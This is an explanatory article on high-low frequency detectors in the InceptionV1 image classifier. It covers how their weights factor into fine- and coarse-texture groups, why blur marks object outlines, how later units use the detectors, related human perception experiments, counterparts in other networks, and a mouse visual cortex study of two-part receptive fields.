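At any position, the HF-factor's value is 0.93 times the activation of its leading conv2d2 unit, plus 0.73 times that of the next, and so on. The coefficients fall off slowly. In conv2d2, the fifth coefficient is 59% of the first for the HF-factor and 77% for the LF-factor, so each factor depends substantially on several units. This may explain why the factors respond fairly similarly to different orientations, since a sum of units that detect differently oriented textures can respond to any of them.

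Coefficients are comparable within a factor but not between factors, because doubling every entry in a factor's channel part and halving every entry in its spatial part leaves their product unchanged. The smaller numbers for the LF-factor therefore don't show that the detectors give less weight to coarse texture. Small differences also deserve some caution. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that finding the best one-sided factorization is NP-hard even for a single factor, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. It also shows that some tables have no best solution.

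### Testing the factors with synthetic images

A factor whose picture looks like a generic fine texture might still respond only to certain fine textures, so Schubert and colleagues measured the factors' responses to synthetic images. Each image contained a region of one frequency rather than two contrasting halves, because the factors don't correspond to a border. They varied the pattern's frequency and orientation.

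The factors' responses depended strongly on frequency and only slightly on rotation. On average across all orientations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The pattern consisted of perpendicular cosine waves and didn't look exactly the same at every angle, so the images themselves could account for some of the variation with rotation.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the unoriented-parts account because it doesn't depend on interpreting a visualization. The curves show which factor responds more strongly to finer patterns, but without an image size they don't give the frequency in cpi where the balance shifts from one factor to the other. The wavelengths ranged from the full width of the input image to a tenth of it. In a 224-pixel image the shortest would be about 22 pixels, longer than the 19-pixel receptive field of a conv2d2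 unit, so the test images may have been smaller.

### Mirror-image weights

The spatial parts of the two factors are nearly mirror images. Wherever a detector's weights for the HF-factor are positive, its weights for the LF-factor are negative, and the other way round. If the symmetry were exact, a detector's activation would be approximately

a(d) ≈ max(0, b + Σₚ s(d, p) · [HF(p) − LF(p)])

where HF(p) and LF(p) are the two factors' values at position p, suitably scaled, and s(d, p) is positive on the side where the detector prefers fine detail and negative on the other. This is the comparison from the worked example, extended to two dimensions.

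It is tempting to take the symmetry as evidence that the network has two separate components and balances them against each other. An identity in Gillis and Kumar's paper is a reason for caution. Any factorization M = A · B can become a one-sided one if B is split into its positive part B₊ and its negative part B₋:

M = A · B₊ + (−A) · B₋

The spatial patterns A and −A are then exact mirror images, regardless of the data. Suppose three lower units have the (left, right) weights (1, −1), (0.8, −0.8) and (−1, 1). A single factor with the pattern (1, −1) describes all three, with coefficients 1, 0.8 and −1. The one-sided method does not allow the coefficient −1, so it uses a second factor with the pattern (−1, 1) for the third unit.

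So the near-symmetry fits a single scale running from fine to coarse just as well as it fits two distinct components. It does rule out a detector that uses fine texture and ignores coarse texture, because such a detector would have no strong LF-factor. But it doesn't show that the two groups of units respond to fine and coarse patterns, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the tuning curves.

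### Exceptions and approximations

A few conv2d2 units respond to different textures on different sides, which makes them candidates for oriented parts of the detector. Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from one of them, conv2d2 181, to the detector mixed3a 70. If the detector used this unit for its oriented structure, the weights should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they resemble those of an ordinary member of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that conv2d2 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

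This exception fits the unoriented-parts account better than one would expect from the unit's structure. However, it is only one connection between one unit and one detector, and the slight positive bias is consistent with a small oriented contribution.

An experiment on a different classifier weakly supports the same conclusion. Konz and colleagues found that their linear probes for high-low frequency images were more accurate in the intermediate layers than in the earliest and latest ones. The probes would probably have done better in the early layers if those layers already had good oriented detectors. But the test set was so small that the full range of accuracy across layers amounts to roughly three images.

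Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck may be part of the reason the factors came out so cleanly, since its structure closely resembles the factorization they applied. All 128 units on the 3 by 3 path share the same 96 channels, and each channel is a fixed mixture of conv2d2 units. If training happened to gather the fine and coarse textures into a few of these channels, every detector that used them would have the same two groups.

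The bottleneck can't force a two-factor result by itself. The published factorization covers six detectors with nine positions each, which makes a table of 54 rows. At most 54 unrestricted factors are needed to reproduce such a table exactly, so the bottleneck's 96 channels impose no real limit on it. The bottleneck could still make a shared solution easier for training to find. The researchers respond to this concern with evidence that similar factors appear in other networks without this bottleneck.

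Ignoring the non-linear steps is harder to defend. A max-pooling step lies between conv2d2 and the detectors, and Szegedy and colleagues specify a rectifier after every convolution, including the bottleneck. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* treats the bottleneck and the convolution after it as a single weight matrix despite the rectifier between them. Tracing the connections back to conv2d1 also ignores the rectifier in conv2d2. Schubert and colleagues concede that removing the non-linearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but defend it as a rough guide to what would happen if the units in between were active.

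The worked example fails completely without its rectifiers, which turn alternating light and dark into an amount of texture. The expanded weights begin at conv2d2 or conv2d1, where the outputs have already passed through at least one rectifier, so the approximation leaves this step intact and affects only what happens afterwards.

Expanded weights can hide a unit's influence because they leave out the rectifiers between layers. Voss and colleagues give an example from the layer after the high-low frequency detectors, where detectors of both polarities excite the boundary detector mixed3b 345. Suppose a fine-texture unit has (left, right) weights of (1, −1) to one detector and (−1, 1) to its mirror image. If the boundary detector adds the two, the expanded weights are (0, 0), as though fine texture had no influence. In the real network, each detector's output passes through its own rectifier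 before the addition, so fine texture on either side can activate the boundary detector. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation for conv2d2 89, one of the texture units that feed the high-low frequency detectors.

Cancellation of this kind hides connections, so it is unlikely to have produced the clear two-sided pattern in mixed3a. Expanded weights can also overstate a connection, because a weight can be large even if the bottleneck channel that carries it is rarely active on real images. Voss and colleagues mention ways to check, such as taking the gradient on particular images or factorizing the gradients from many images. They add that researchers usually look only at the largest weights and don't know how much the long tail of small ones matters.

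A more direct test would be to silence the units of the HF-factor, then those of the LF-factor, and measure how much each detector's response to real photographs falls. If the account is right, silencing the HF-factor should remove most of the response to sharp feathers beside a blank wall, while silencing the LF-factor should reduce the response more when the background is blurred. Neither *High-Low Frequency Detectors* nor *Visualizing Weights* reports such an experiment.

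## Why a change of frequency can signal an object's edge

The weights explain how a detector compares the two sides of its receptive field, but not why a network trained only to name objects would learn to make this comparison. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and Entezari and Bair both connect it with finding where objects end. For photographs, the argument has four premises:

1. Photographers usually focus on their subject.
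2. A lens focused on the subject blurs things at other distances, which removes their high frequencies.
3. The frequency content of the picture therefore changes at the subject's outline.
4. A network that has to recognise the subject benefits from finding its outline, and so from detecting the change.

### Focus and blur

The claim about photographers rests mainly on Entezari and Bair's observation that in the datasets used for classification contests, many categories, such as birds and insects, contain photographs of a sharp object on a blurred background. They don't give a count, so it is unclear how far this holds for ImageNet as a whole.

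The effect of the lens follows from geometry. A lens focused at distance s turns a point at distance d into a disc on the sensor, with diameter

c = A · L/(s − L) · |d − s|/d

where A is the width of the aperture and L is the focal length. Suppose a photographer focuses on a hummingbird 3 metres away, using a 200 mm lens with a 50 mm aperture and a sensor 36 mm wide. A point in the garden 10 metres from the camera spreads into a disc 2.5 mm across, or about 16 pixels in a 224-pixel copy of the picture. A disc of that size wipes out a grating of about 18 cpi and leaves at most 13% of the amplitude of anything finer. At 5 cpi, though, it leaves about 86%, so the garden keeps its broad patches of colour but loses its leaves.

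The argument fails when the background is close to the bird or the camera is small. By the same formula, each point on a leaf 10 cm behind the bird spreads over less than one pixel, so the leaf looks about as sharp as the feathers. The branch under the bird's feet is at the same distance as the bird and doesn't blur at all. With a small camera that has a 6 mm lens, a 3.3 mm aperture and an 8 mm sensor, even a point in the garden would spread over only about a tenth of a pixel, and nearly everything in the picture would be in focus.

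Besides defocus, Entezari and Bair list cast shadows, shading on smooth surfaces, scattering by air or water, and movement as sources of blur. Sensor noise arises after the light passes through the lens, so it adds fine grain to the blurred garden as well as to the bird.

### Outlines and frequency changes that don't match

In a picture in deep focus, the frequency can still change at an object's outline if the object and the background have different textures. The cue disappears when the textures are equally fine, as with a small bird in grass. A smooth apple in front of sharp gravel does produce a change, but the fine detail is in the background instead of the object. *A spatial frequency effect on perceived depth* (Brown and Weisstein, 1988) gives a similar example from film, in which the out-of-focus back of one person partly hides a sharply focused person further away.

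Frequency can also change inside an object, as it does between the brushed metal and shiny screen of the MP3 player, or along an object that extends away from the camera. Entezari and Bair found that AlexNet's output units for steam locomotives and computer keyboards, objects with a strong gradient in depth, met their strict criterion for blur selectivity. Blur may help to identify a keyboard without marking its edge. The change from sharp keys to blurred ones might be too gradual to activate a high-low frequency detector, whose receptive field is only about 43 pixels wide.

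| Scene | Frequency change at the outline? | Side with finer detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bird, blurred garden | Yes | Object |
| Smooth apple, sharp gravel | Yes | Background |
| Blurred person in front of a sharp one | Yes | Background |
| Sharp bird in sharp, equally fine grass | Little or none | Neither |
| Bird's feet on a branch | Only if the textures differ | Either |
| Brushed metal beside a shiny screen | Change is inside the object | Not applicable |

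These cases weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a useful cue only has to be more common at outlines than elsewhere. Suppose 10% of the positions in a picture lie on an outline, and the frequency changes at half of these but at only a tenth of the others. Finding a change then multiplies the odds of an outline by 0.5/0.1 = 5, from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 36%. If a colour change were four times as common at outlines as elsewhere, finding one as well would raise the probability to 69%, provided the two cues were independent both at outlines and away from them. Multiplying the odds by these factors is equivalent to adding logarithms, so a unit that takes a weighted sum of several cues can approximate this calculation.

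Frequency is especially useful where brightness is misleading. A shadow across a lawn creates a strong brightness edge, but the grass is equally fine on both sides, so the frequency stays about the same. Sterk, Arena and DiMattina (2025), in *Effects of luminance, texture and blur on classification of image patches*, describe earlier work on networks trained to distinguish shadow edges from occlusion edges, where one surface hides part of another. The networks were sensitive to the sharpness of the boundary and to differences in texture. This suggests that these cues help distinguish the two kinds of edge in natural images, but a network trained specifically to classify edges may use them more than a network trained to name objects.

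The least certain part of the argument is that finding edges helps an object classifier. ImageNet training rewards a network for the correct label whether or not it finds the object's outline, and a network could perhaps recognise some birds from the texture of their feathers alone. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the detectors to find outlines comes from their connections to the next layer.

### How mixed3b uses the detectors

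Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Their measure was the L2 norm, which for a unit k is

‖w(k)‖ = √(Σ w(k, d, p)²)

where the sum runs over every detector d and every position p in the unit's window. Squaring makes a weight of −2 count as much as one of +2, so the ranking finds units that the detectors strongly inhibit as well as units they strongly excite.

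Eight of the top twenty units help detect some kind of boundary. The detectors also contribute to units for bumps, divots, lines and curves, and to at least one centre-surround unit, which compares the middle of its receptive field with the area around it. Schubert and colleagues still describe boundary detection as by far the detectors' main contribution to later units.

Whether eight boundary detectors out of twenty is a lot depends on how common they are in the layer. If they made up a twentieth of mixed3b's 480 units, a random sample of twenty would contain one on average, and eight would be a large excess. If they made up a third, a random sample would contain six or seven, and eight would be close to what chance would produce. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of what each unit detects.

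The clearest example is mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries. It is excited by high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical line, and their positive weights are arranged along a vertical line. Ordinary edge units, colour-contrast units and units that detect the ends of lines also excite it. Edge units supply some of the largest weights to object boundary detectors in general, so a frequency change is only one of several cues.

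Detectors of both polarities excite mixed3b 345. Let u be the amount by which the texture on the left is finer than the texture on the right. In a simplified version without constants, the two detectors output max(0, u) and max(0, −u). If the boundary unit gives them equal weights, it receives an input proportional to

max(0, u) + max(0, −u) = |u|

The sum is therefore the same for the row of fast and slow stripes in the earlier worked example and for its mirror image. So the boundary unit can respond equally to a bird on the left of a blurred garden and one on the right, and it can also respond to the apple in front of the gravel. Because the response doesn't depend on polarity, the cue works whether the object or the background has the finer detail, which makes it less dependent on photographers' habits.

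Schubert and colleagues found that polarity also made little difference in three other object boundary detectors, mixed3b 376, 368 and 151. When they grouped the incoming high-low frequency detectors by orientation alone, the weights within each group were similar.

Some later units use negative weights because they respond to a shape that should continue without interruption in a certain direction, and a frequency boundary that cuts across that direction is evidence against the shape. For example, a unit might respond to a narrow vertical strip, such as a tree trunk. Frequency changes at the trunk's left and right edges would each add 0.2 to the unit's input, for a total of 0.4. If something cut across the trunk, a third detector would respond to the horizontal boundary and subtract 0.2, halving the total.

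Schubert and colleagues show this combination of excitation and inhibition in the real weights of mixed3b 314, a unit for double boundaries. They interpret strong inhibition as a sign that the object continues where there might otherwise have been a boundary. But this is limited evidence of continuity, because a high-low frequency detector also stays inactive at a boundary between two equally fine surfaces, such as two similar trunks that overlap.

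All of this evidence comes from connection weights and selected examples. A large weight doesn't show how often the connection matters on real photographs, or whether the boundary unit depends on it. A sharp bird usually differs from its blurred background in colour and brightness too, so mixed3b 345 might fire at the bird's outline even without input from the high-low frequency detectors.

A more direct test would be to remove the detectors and measure boundary detection or classification accuracy, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no such experiment. Entezari and Bair leave open how later layers combine the outputs of AlexNet's similar units to separate objects from backgrounds and classify the objects. A good experiment would use both ordinary photographs and synthetic pictures in which frequency is the only cue to a boundary. It would also need a control that removes fifteen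 other units from mixed3a, since losing any 6% of the layer might reduce accuracy.

### Which side the edge belongs to

Adding the two polarities together gives |u|, which is the same whichever side is finer, so a unit like mixed3b 345 marks an edge but does not indicate which side is the object. Vision scientists call this missing information border ownership or edge assignment. In *Edge-Region Grouping in Figure-Ground Organization and Depth Perception*, Palmer and Brooks explain that an edge belongs to one side because, when one opaque surface hides part of another, the edge between them in the image is the physical edge of the nearer surface.

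The rest of the network may still have access to polarity. Schubert and colleagues claim only that later units often ignore it, and another unit could take its input mainly from detectors of one polarity. A possible example is a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. According to Entezari and Bair, it responds to areas of background blur surrounded by sharp forms, and sharp objects surrounded by blur suppress it. A unit that depended only on the presence of a frequency change could not distinguish these two arrangements.

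When two regions differ in frequency, people tend to see the one with the higher frequency as the object. In 1986, Klymenko and Weisstein filled the two regions of ambiguous patterns with gratings of different frequencies. Observers reported which region looked like the figure (the object in front) and which like the background. *Spatial and temporal frequency in figure-ground organization* (Klymenko, Weisstein and colleagues, 1989) replots the results for one of these patterns. In all 20 arrangements of frequencies, observers saw the lower-frequency region as the background more than half the time.

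The 1989 study repeated the test with 24 new observers. Each looked at a circle divided into eight sectors and used a joystick to report which set of alternate sectors was in front. The coarse grating had 1 cycle per degree of visual angle, or about 6 cycles across the circle. The fine grating had 4 cycles per degree for half of the observers and 8 for the others, or about 23 and 45 cycles across. The researchers had first adjusted the gratings so that their contrast looked equal.

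With stationary gratings of 1 and 4 cycles per degree, observers saw a given set of sectors as the background 76% of the time when it contained the coarse grating and 32% of the time when it contained the fine one. With gratings of 1 and 8 cycles per degree, the figures were 70% and 14%. But faster flicker also makes a region look more like background. When Klymenko and colleagues made the finer grating flicker faster, neither spatial frequency nor flicker rate consistently determined which region observers saw as the background.

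Brown and Weisstein tested spatial frequency against stereo vision, which estimates depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. Twelve observers looked at horizontal bands filled with gratings. When the gratings' frequencies differed by two octaves or more, the observers saw the coarser bands in front only 12% to 19% of the time, and whether the stereo images placed those bands nearer or further had no significant effect. When the frequencies differed by only 1.32 octaves, the observers saw the coarser bands in front 57% to 65% of the time. The preference for seeing the finer bands in front therefore seems to require a fairly large difference in frequency.

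In a later experiment, Brown and Weisstein replaced the smooth sine-wave gratings with square-wave gratings, which have abrupt edges between their stripes. This time observers adjusted the stereo depth until the bands looked equally distant, and the difference in stripe spacing no longer had a measurable effect. Even a coarse square wave contains high frequencies, at odd multiples of its basic frequency, so the result suggests that a region looks further away because it lacks fine detail, not because its stripes are wide. Ding, Tran and colleagues found mouse cells that prefer boundaries between high and low frequencies, and they note the parallel with human perception in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026).

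The side with finer detail isn't always the nearer one, because a lens blurs surfaces both in front of and behind the one in focus. Palmer and Brooks argue that the blur of the edge can show which side is nearer. The edge belongs to the nearer surface, so it should be about as sharp or as blurred as that surface's texture.

To test this, they showed 13 students a square divided by a curved edge, with sharp dots on one side and blurred dots on the other. The edge itself was sharp in half the trials and blurred in the rest. Each picture appeared for a quarter of a second, and the students reported which side, if either, looked nearer and more like an object. They tended to choose the side whose sharpness matched the edge's, even when that side was blurred. The effect was stronger when the matching side was sharp, which suggests that sharpness also has some influence of its own.

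Palmer and Brooks use this result to reinterpret the experiments with gratings. The borders between regions in Klymenko and Weisstein's patterns were sharp, so they matched the finer grating better than the coarser one. In their view, many of the observers' choices depended more on how well the edge matched the texture than on a general preference for high frequencies.

Matching the edge to the texture gives the right answer for both the sharp bird and the blurred person in the film scene, because the bird's outline is sharp and the person's is blurred. A network could do something similar by combining a high-low frequency detector's polarity with the sharpness of the edge. The unit mixed3b 345 receives input from both high-low frequency detectors and edge units, but it responds to either polarity, so its output can't show which side the edge matches.

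## The same feature in other networks and in mouse visual cortex

High-low frequency detectors would be more interesting if they occurred in many visual systems and not only in InceptionV1. But two systems can have the same feature in different senses. Their detectors may respond alike, firing when one side of the receptive field has finer detail than the other. They may also be built alike, each comparing a group of fine-texture inputs with a group of coarse-texture inputs. Or they may serve the same function, such as helping to find the edges of objects.

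Evidence that two detectors respond similarly doesn't establish that they are built or used similarly. A circuit made of oriented parts could have the same tuning curves as one made of unoriented parts, and a network could use an identical detector to recognise computer keyboards instead of finding outlines.

### Other convolutional networks

Schubert and colleagues found counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors in three other image classifiers:

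| Network | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Relative depth is the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The depths may be similar partly because a unit has to cover enough of the image to compare two sides of its receptive field. AlexNet's first layer uses windows 11 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart. Pooling widens the receptive field to 19 pixels and the spacing to 8, and the 5 by 5 convolution in the second layer then widens the field to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. This is close to the 43 pixels of a detector in InceptionV1's mixed3a, although AlexNet reaches its size after two convolutions and InceptionV1 after five.

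The counterparts are individual units rather than combinations chosen to imitate the originals. Schubert and colleagues report that each network's family of units covers all 360 degrees of orientation. However, their published comparison uses feature visualizations, and they give tuning curves only for InceptionV1. The evidence for similar responses is probably strongest in AlexNet, because Entezari and Bair looked at photographs instead of visualizations and identified dozens of units in the same layer that detect boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

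To compare how the other networks build these detectors, Schubert and colleagues factorized the detectors' incoming weights, as they had for InceptionV1. They again found two factors with nearly opposite spatial weights, one that looked like a generic fine texture and one like a generic coarse texture. This makes it less likely that InceptionV1's bottleneck produced its two clean factors, because the other networks' weights didn't pass through that kind of bottleneck. In AlexNet, the factors consist of first-layer units, so the circuit is about as simple as the earlier worked example.

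The number of factors is uninformative because Schubert and colleagues asked for the two strongest in each network. The opposite weights are also inconclusive because, as in InceptionV1, they could come from a single scale. The factors' resemblance to fine and coarse textures is more informative, but the researchers don't report measuring the factors' responses to synthetic images in the other networks.

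This is also a small sample of networks. The article names InceptionV4 when it shows the counterparts but InceptionV3 when it shows the factors, so there may be four additional networks, or one of the labels may be wrong. Either way, the Inception networks belong to the same family of architectures as InceptionV1. Schubert and colleagues don't say how many networks they searched or whether any lacked the detectors.

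They also looked at a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, and found three candidate detectors, for the directions down-up, left-right and up-down. They expect most practical datasets to produce such detectors, although they can imagine a synthetic one that wouldn't. One could test whether lens blur is the main reason the detectors develop by training the same network on ordinary photographs and on versions of the same scenes in deep focus. If it is, the second network should have fewer or weaker detectors. Comparing ImageNet with Places can't isolate the effect of blur because the two collections differ in many other ways.

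The comparison with other networks covers the detectors and their inputs but not the later units that use them, so the evidence that the detectors help find object boundaries still comes from InceptionV1.

### Later work on shared features

More recent studies use better tools for finding features, but they provide only indirect evidence about high-low frequency detectors. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many features as units on the part of mixed3a that contains these detectors, but didn't report whether the fifteen detectors correspond to fifteen features or more.

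*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduces a method that automatically groups features into families. The method learns from a layer's responses to each image at 16 rotations and to the mirror image of each rotation, so every learned feature includes a record of how it changes as the image turns. In mixed3b, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had previously sorted by eye. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn.

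Gorton mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a known example of a rotated family but studied the layer after theirs. Applying the method to mixed3a would show whether the detectors form a family when nobody has selected them in advance.

Vision transformers are a harder test of universality because they cut the image into square patches and exchange information between them, instead of moving small filters across the whole picture. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled 200 features in every layer of three transformers, about 6,600 in total. They report that transformers, like convolutional networks, learn features for edges, curves and low-frequency textures. They also measured tuning curves for curve detectors in an early layer and found that the detectors together covered every angle.

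A feature for low-frequency texture could be part of a high-low frequency detector, but it isn't one by itself. Early transformer features also tend to depend on single patches. Kim and colleagues describe a corner detector in the first layer that fires when a corner fits inside one patch but not when it is split between patches. A frequency detector with this limitation would miss a border that runs exactly between two patches, because each patch would contain only feathers or only blur. A later layer could still find the border by comparing the patches.

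*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits one shared set of features to three vision models, including the transformer DINOv2. It finds shared features at both low and high levels of abstraction, and the more widely shared ones tend to be more important in the models. This makes a shared frequency-contrast feature more plausible, but it doesn't show that transformers have one.

### Recording and modelling mouse neurons

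The mouse study looks for the feature in a system much less like the original network: the primary visual cortex, or V1, which is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe two main types of V1 cell. Simple cells respond to bars of a certain orientation and width at a certain position, while complex cells respond to similar bars but tolerate changes in their position.

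In a standard model, a simple cell is a Gabor filter followed by a rectifier. A complex cell combines the outputs g₁ and g₂ of two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a wavelength apart:

a = √(g₁² + g₂²)

As a grating moves sideways, g₁ varies roughly as a cosine and g₂ as a sine. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the cell's response stays about the same. This kind of tolerance is called an invariance, and Ding and colleagues wanted to find others without guessing them in advance.

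The researchers showed 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet to awake mice with their heads held still. Each photograph appeared for half a second while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. A hundred of the photographs appeared ten times each, so the researchers could estimate how much a neuron's response to the same image varied.

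They then trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response to any image. Its three convolutional layers were shared by all the recorded neurons, with a separate output for each neuron and corrections for eye movements, pupil size and running speed. Ding and colleagues scored the predictions with a normalized correlation,

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

where CC_abs is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new images, and CC_max is the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability allows. The median was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the model accounts for roughly half of the variation that any model could predict from the image.

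### Finding images that excite a neuron

The model made it possible to use feature visualization on a mouse neuron. Ding and colleagues first generated the image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 noisy copies of this most exciting image and changed them to minimise

L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of r*. The second term increases the distance between the two most similar images, and λ sets that term's weight. The resulting 20 images, which the researchers call varied exciting inputs, should all excite the neuron strongly while differing as much as possible.

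This is close to the diversity method that Schubert and colleagues used on unit 136 of mixed3a, but Ding and colleagues also tested their images on real neurons. They trained the model overnight, then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, less than the predicted 85%.

To check whether any small change to the most exciting image would have worked equally well, the researchers changed it at random, keeping the altered images closer to the original than any of the varied images were. These produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural photographs chosen to be equally close produced 63%. The differences between the varied images were also visible to the mouse's visual system, since a simple classifier using the activity of all the recorded neurons could tell two of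 the images apart with a median accuracy of 80%.

### Two-part receptive fields

Many of the image sets had a similar structure. Part of the receptive field contained almost the same pattern in every image, while the rest contained what looked like different pieces cut from one sheet of patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it:

image = m_V · T + m_F · E

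E is the neuron's most exciting image and T is a random crop from a larger texture. The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of E, and m_V fills the remaining, variable part with texture. For comparison, the researchers also made whole-texture images, which filled the entire receptive field with random crops. They showed both kinds to the mice, along with images in which they had removed or exchanged one of the parts:

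| Image shown to the mice | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part image | 86% | Varied exciting images |
| Whole-texture image | 31% | Varied exciting images |
| Fixed part masked out | 74% | Most exciting image |
| Variable part masked out | 33% | Most exciting image |
| Fixed part replaced by random natural patches | 55% | Two-part images |
| Texture replaced by another neuron's texture | 74% | Two-part images |

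The difference between 86% and 31% is good evidence that these neurons tolerate shifts in only part of their receptive field. The comparison is slightly unfair because a two-part image always contains a piece of the most exciting image, while a whole-texture image doesn't. The researchers addressed this by excluding neurons whose two-part images consisted mainly of the fixed piece, and the remaining neurons still responded strongly.

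The masking results suggest that the texture can produce most of these neurons' response alone, and that the fixed pattern adds to it. With the fixed pattern masked, the neurons kept about three quarters of their response, although this may be an overestimate because the masks left some of the pattern visible. The toy detector in the earlier worked example also kept most of its response when its coarse side was blank.

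Most of the neurons tested this way were ones the model had predicted to be unusually tolerant of change. Ding and colleagues repeated the tests with neurons chosen at random from the about 79% of recorded neurons that were reliable and well predicted, and found similar results.

These neurons don't seem to be a separate type of cell. An index of how well a neuron keeps responding as the variable part grows had a median of 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for the V1 neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. The degree of difference among the neurons' exciting images also varied continuously. The University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release about the study, presents them as newly discovered nerve cells, which makes the division sound sharper than it is.

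### Frequency and the outlines of birds

The connection with high-low frequency detectors is that one part usually has finer content than the other. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77% had finer content in the variable part, and about 5% had finer content in the fixed part. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences after the same procedure, so the procedure is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

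That result is for images made by an optimization program. To see whether frequency also mattered in natural images, Ding and colleagues filled one part of each neuron's receptive field with 10,000 crops from bird photographs, one at a time, and kept the most exciting pattern in the other part. They correlated each crop's median frequency with the model's predicted response. The median correlation was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

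Both correlations have the expected sign but are weak. Squaring them shows that, for a typical neuron, frequency accounts for about 1% of the variation in predicted response in the variable part and 2% in the fixed part. Natural crops also differ in orientation, position and many other ways, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain most of the response. Still, a neuron that mainly measured fineness would probably show a stronger relationship.

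The bird photographs came with hand-drawn outlines, so the researchers could also test whether a neuron's two parts matched the division between bird and background. They used the model to search more than a million crops for the 100 that most excited each neuron. For 51% of neurons, bird and background matched the two parts better in these crops than in random ones, with the bird tending to fall on the variable, finer part. For about 5% of neurons, the match was worse than in random crops.

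A bird can differ from its background in many ways, so Ding and colleagues replaced both with gratings and kept the outlines. All the gratings had the same average brightness and contrast. There were two million images of each of four types, and the researchers recorded which type contained each neuron's single most exciting image:

| Type of image | V1 neurons preferring it |
|---|---|
| One grating throughout | 0.9% |
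| Different frequencies, same orientation | 39.2% |
| Different orientations, same frequency | 21.6% |
| Different frequencies and orientations | 38.3% |

99.1% of the neurons preferred an image with a boundary, while 83% of the simulated simple cells and 75% of the simulated complex cells preferred a single grating. The best images also tended to have the finer grating on the variable part, whether that grating filled the bird or the background. This is similar to the polarity of a high-low frequency detector.

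The 99.1% figure is weak evidence that frequency matters. Three of the four types contain a boundary, so random choice would give 75%. A single grating is also the only type that is uniform across the receptive field, so any neuron that prefers different things in the two halves of its field should respond more to one of the other types. The neurons that preferred a boundary provide a better test of frequency. About 78% of them preferred an image with a frequency difference, compared with 67% expected by chance, and about 60% preferred one with an orientation difference. Frequency seems to matter moderately more than orientation.

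"High frequency" also refers to much coarser patterns in mice than in people. In the mouse experiments, the finer gratings had cycles 5.8 to 15.6 degrees of visual angle wide, and the coarser ones had cycles up to 58 degrees wide. In Klymenko and Weisstein's experiments with people, even the coarse grating had a cycle of 1 degree. The mouse neurons and the human observers can share a preference about relative frequency even though the actual frequencies are very different.

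A more serious limitation is that all of the bird and grating tests were run only in the model. The mice saw the varied images, the two-part images and their controls, but not the gratings in the shape of birds. In the press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says that experiments in real mouse brains confirmed the properties predicted by the model. They did confirm the two-part structure, but the preference for frequency boundaries is still a prediction. It is a reasonable one, because the model's predictions for the synthetic images that the mice did see had a median correlation of about 0.75 with the recorded responses.

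### Alternative explanations

Ding and colleagues considered several ways the two-part structure could be an artifact. For example, a microscope might merge the signals of two neighbouring cells, one preferring a fixed pattern and the other a texture. To check this, they recorded from six more mice with Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that detect electrical activity directly. These neurons had similar scores for tolerance and two-part structure to those recorded with the microscope, and the scores didn't depend on how much other cells had contaminated each recording.

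Eye movements could have caused a similar problem, because a pattern moving across the retina might make a neuron look tolerant of shifts. But models trained on trials with small eye movements gave much the same results as those with large ones. The structure also remained when the researchers changed the model's starting point, its architecture or the method for generating images. The structure didn't consistently line up with the area where small dots excited the neuron, which is evidence against an ordinary division into centre and surround.

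They also compared the two-part description with alternatives in the model. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Images with shifting textures in both parts produced 69% of the response to two-part images. Images in which the fixed pattern and the texture overlapped across the whole receptive field produced 88% of that response and had 75% of the two-part images' diversity.

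The 69% figure supports the claim that one part needs a fixed pattern. The 88% figure is weaker evidence that the two parts occupy separate areas, although the loss of diversity is also evidence against the overlapping version. Together, these controls are fairly convincing evidence that the neurons have a two-part structure, but they don't test whether the neurons detect changes in frequency.

### How close the parallel is

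In the abstract of an earlier version of their study, Ding and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They left this out of the published abstract. In the published discussion, they describe a close parallel with high-low frequency detectors and say that the frequency-biased structure may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

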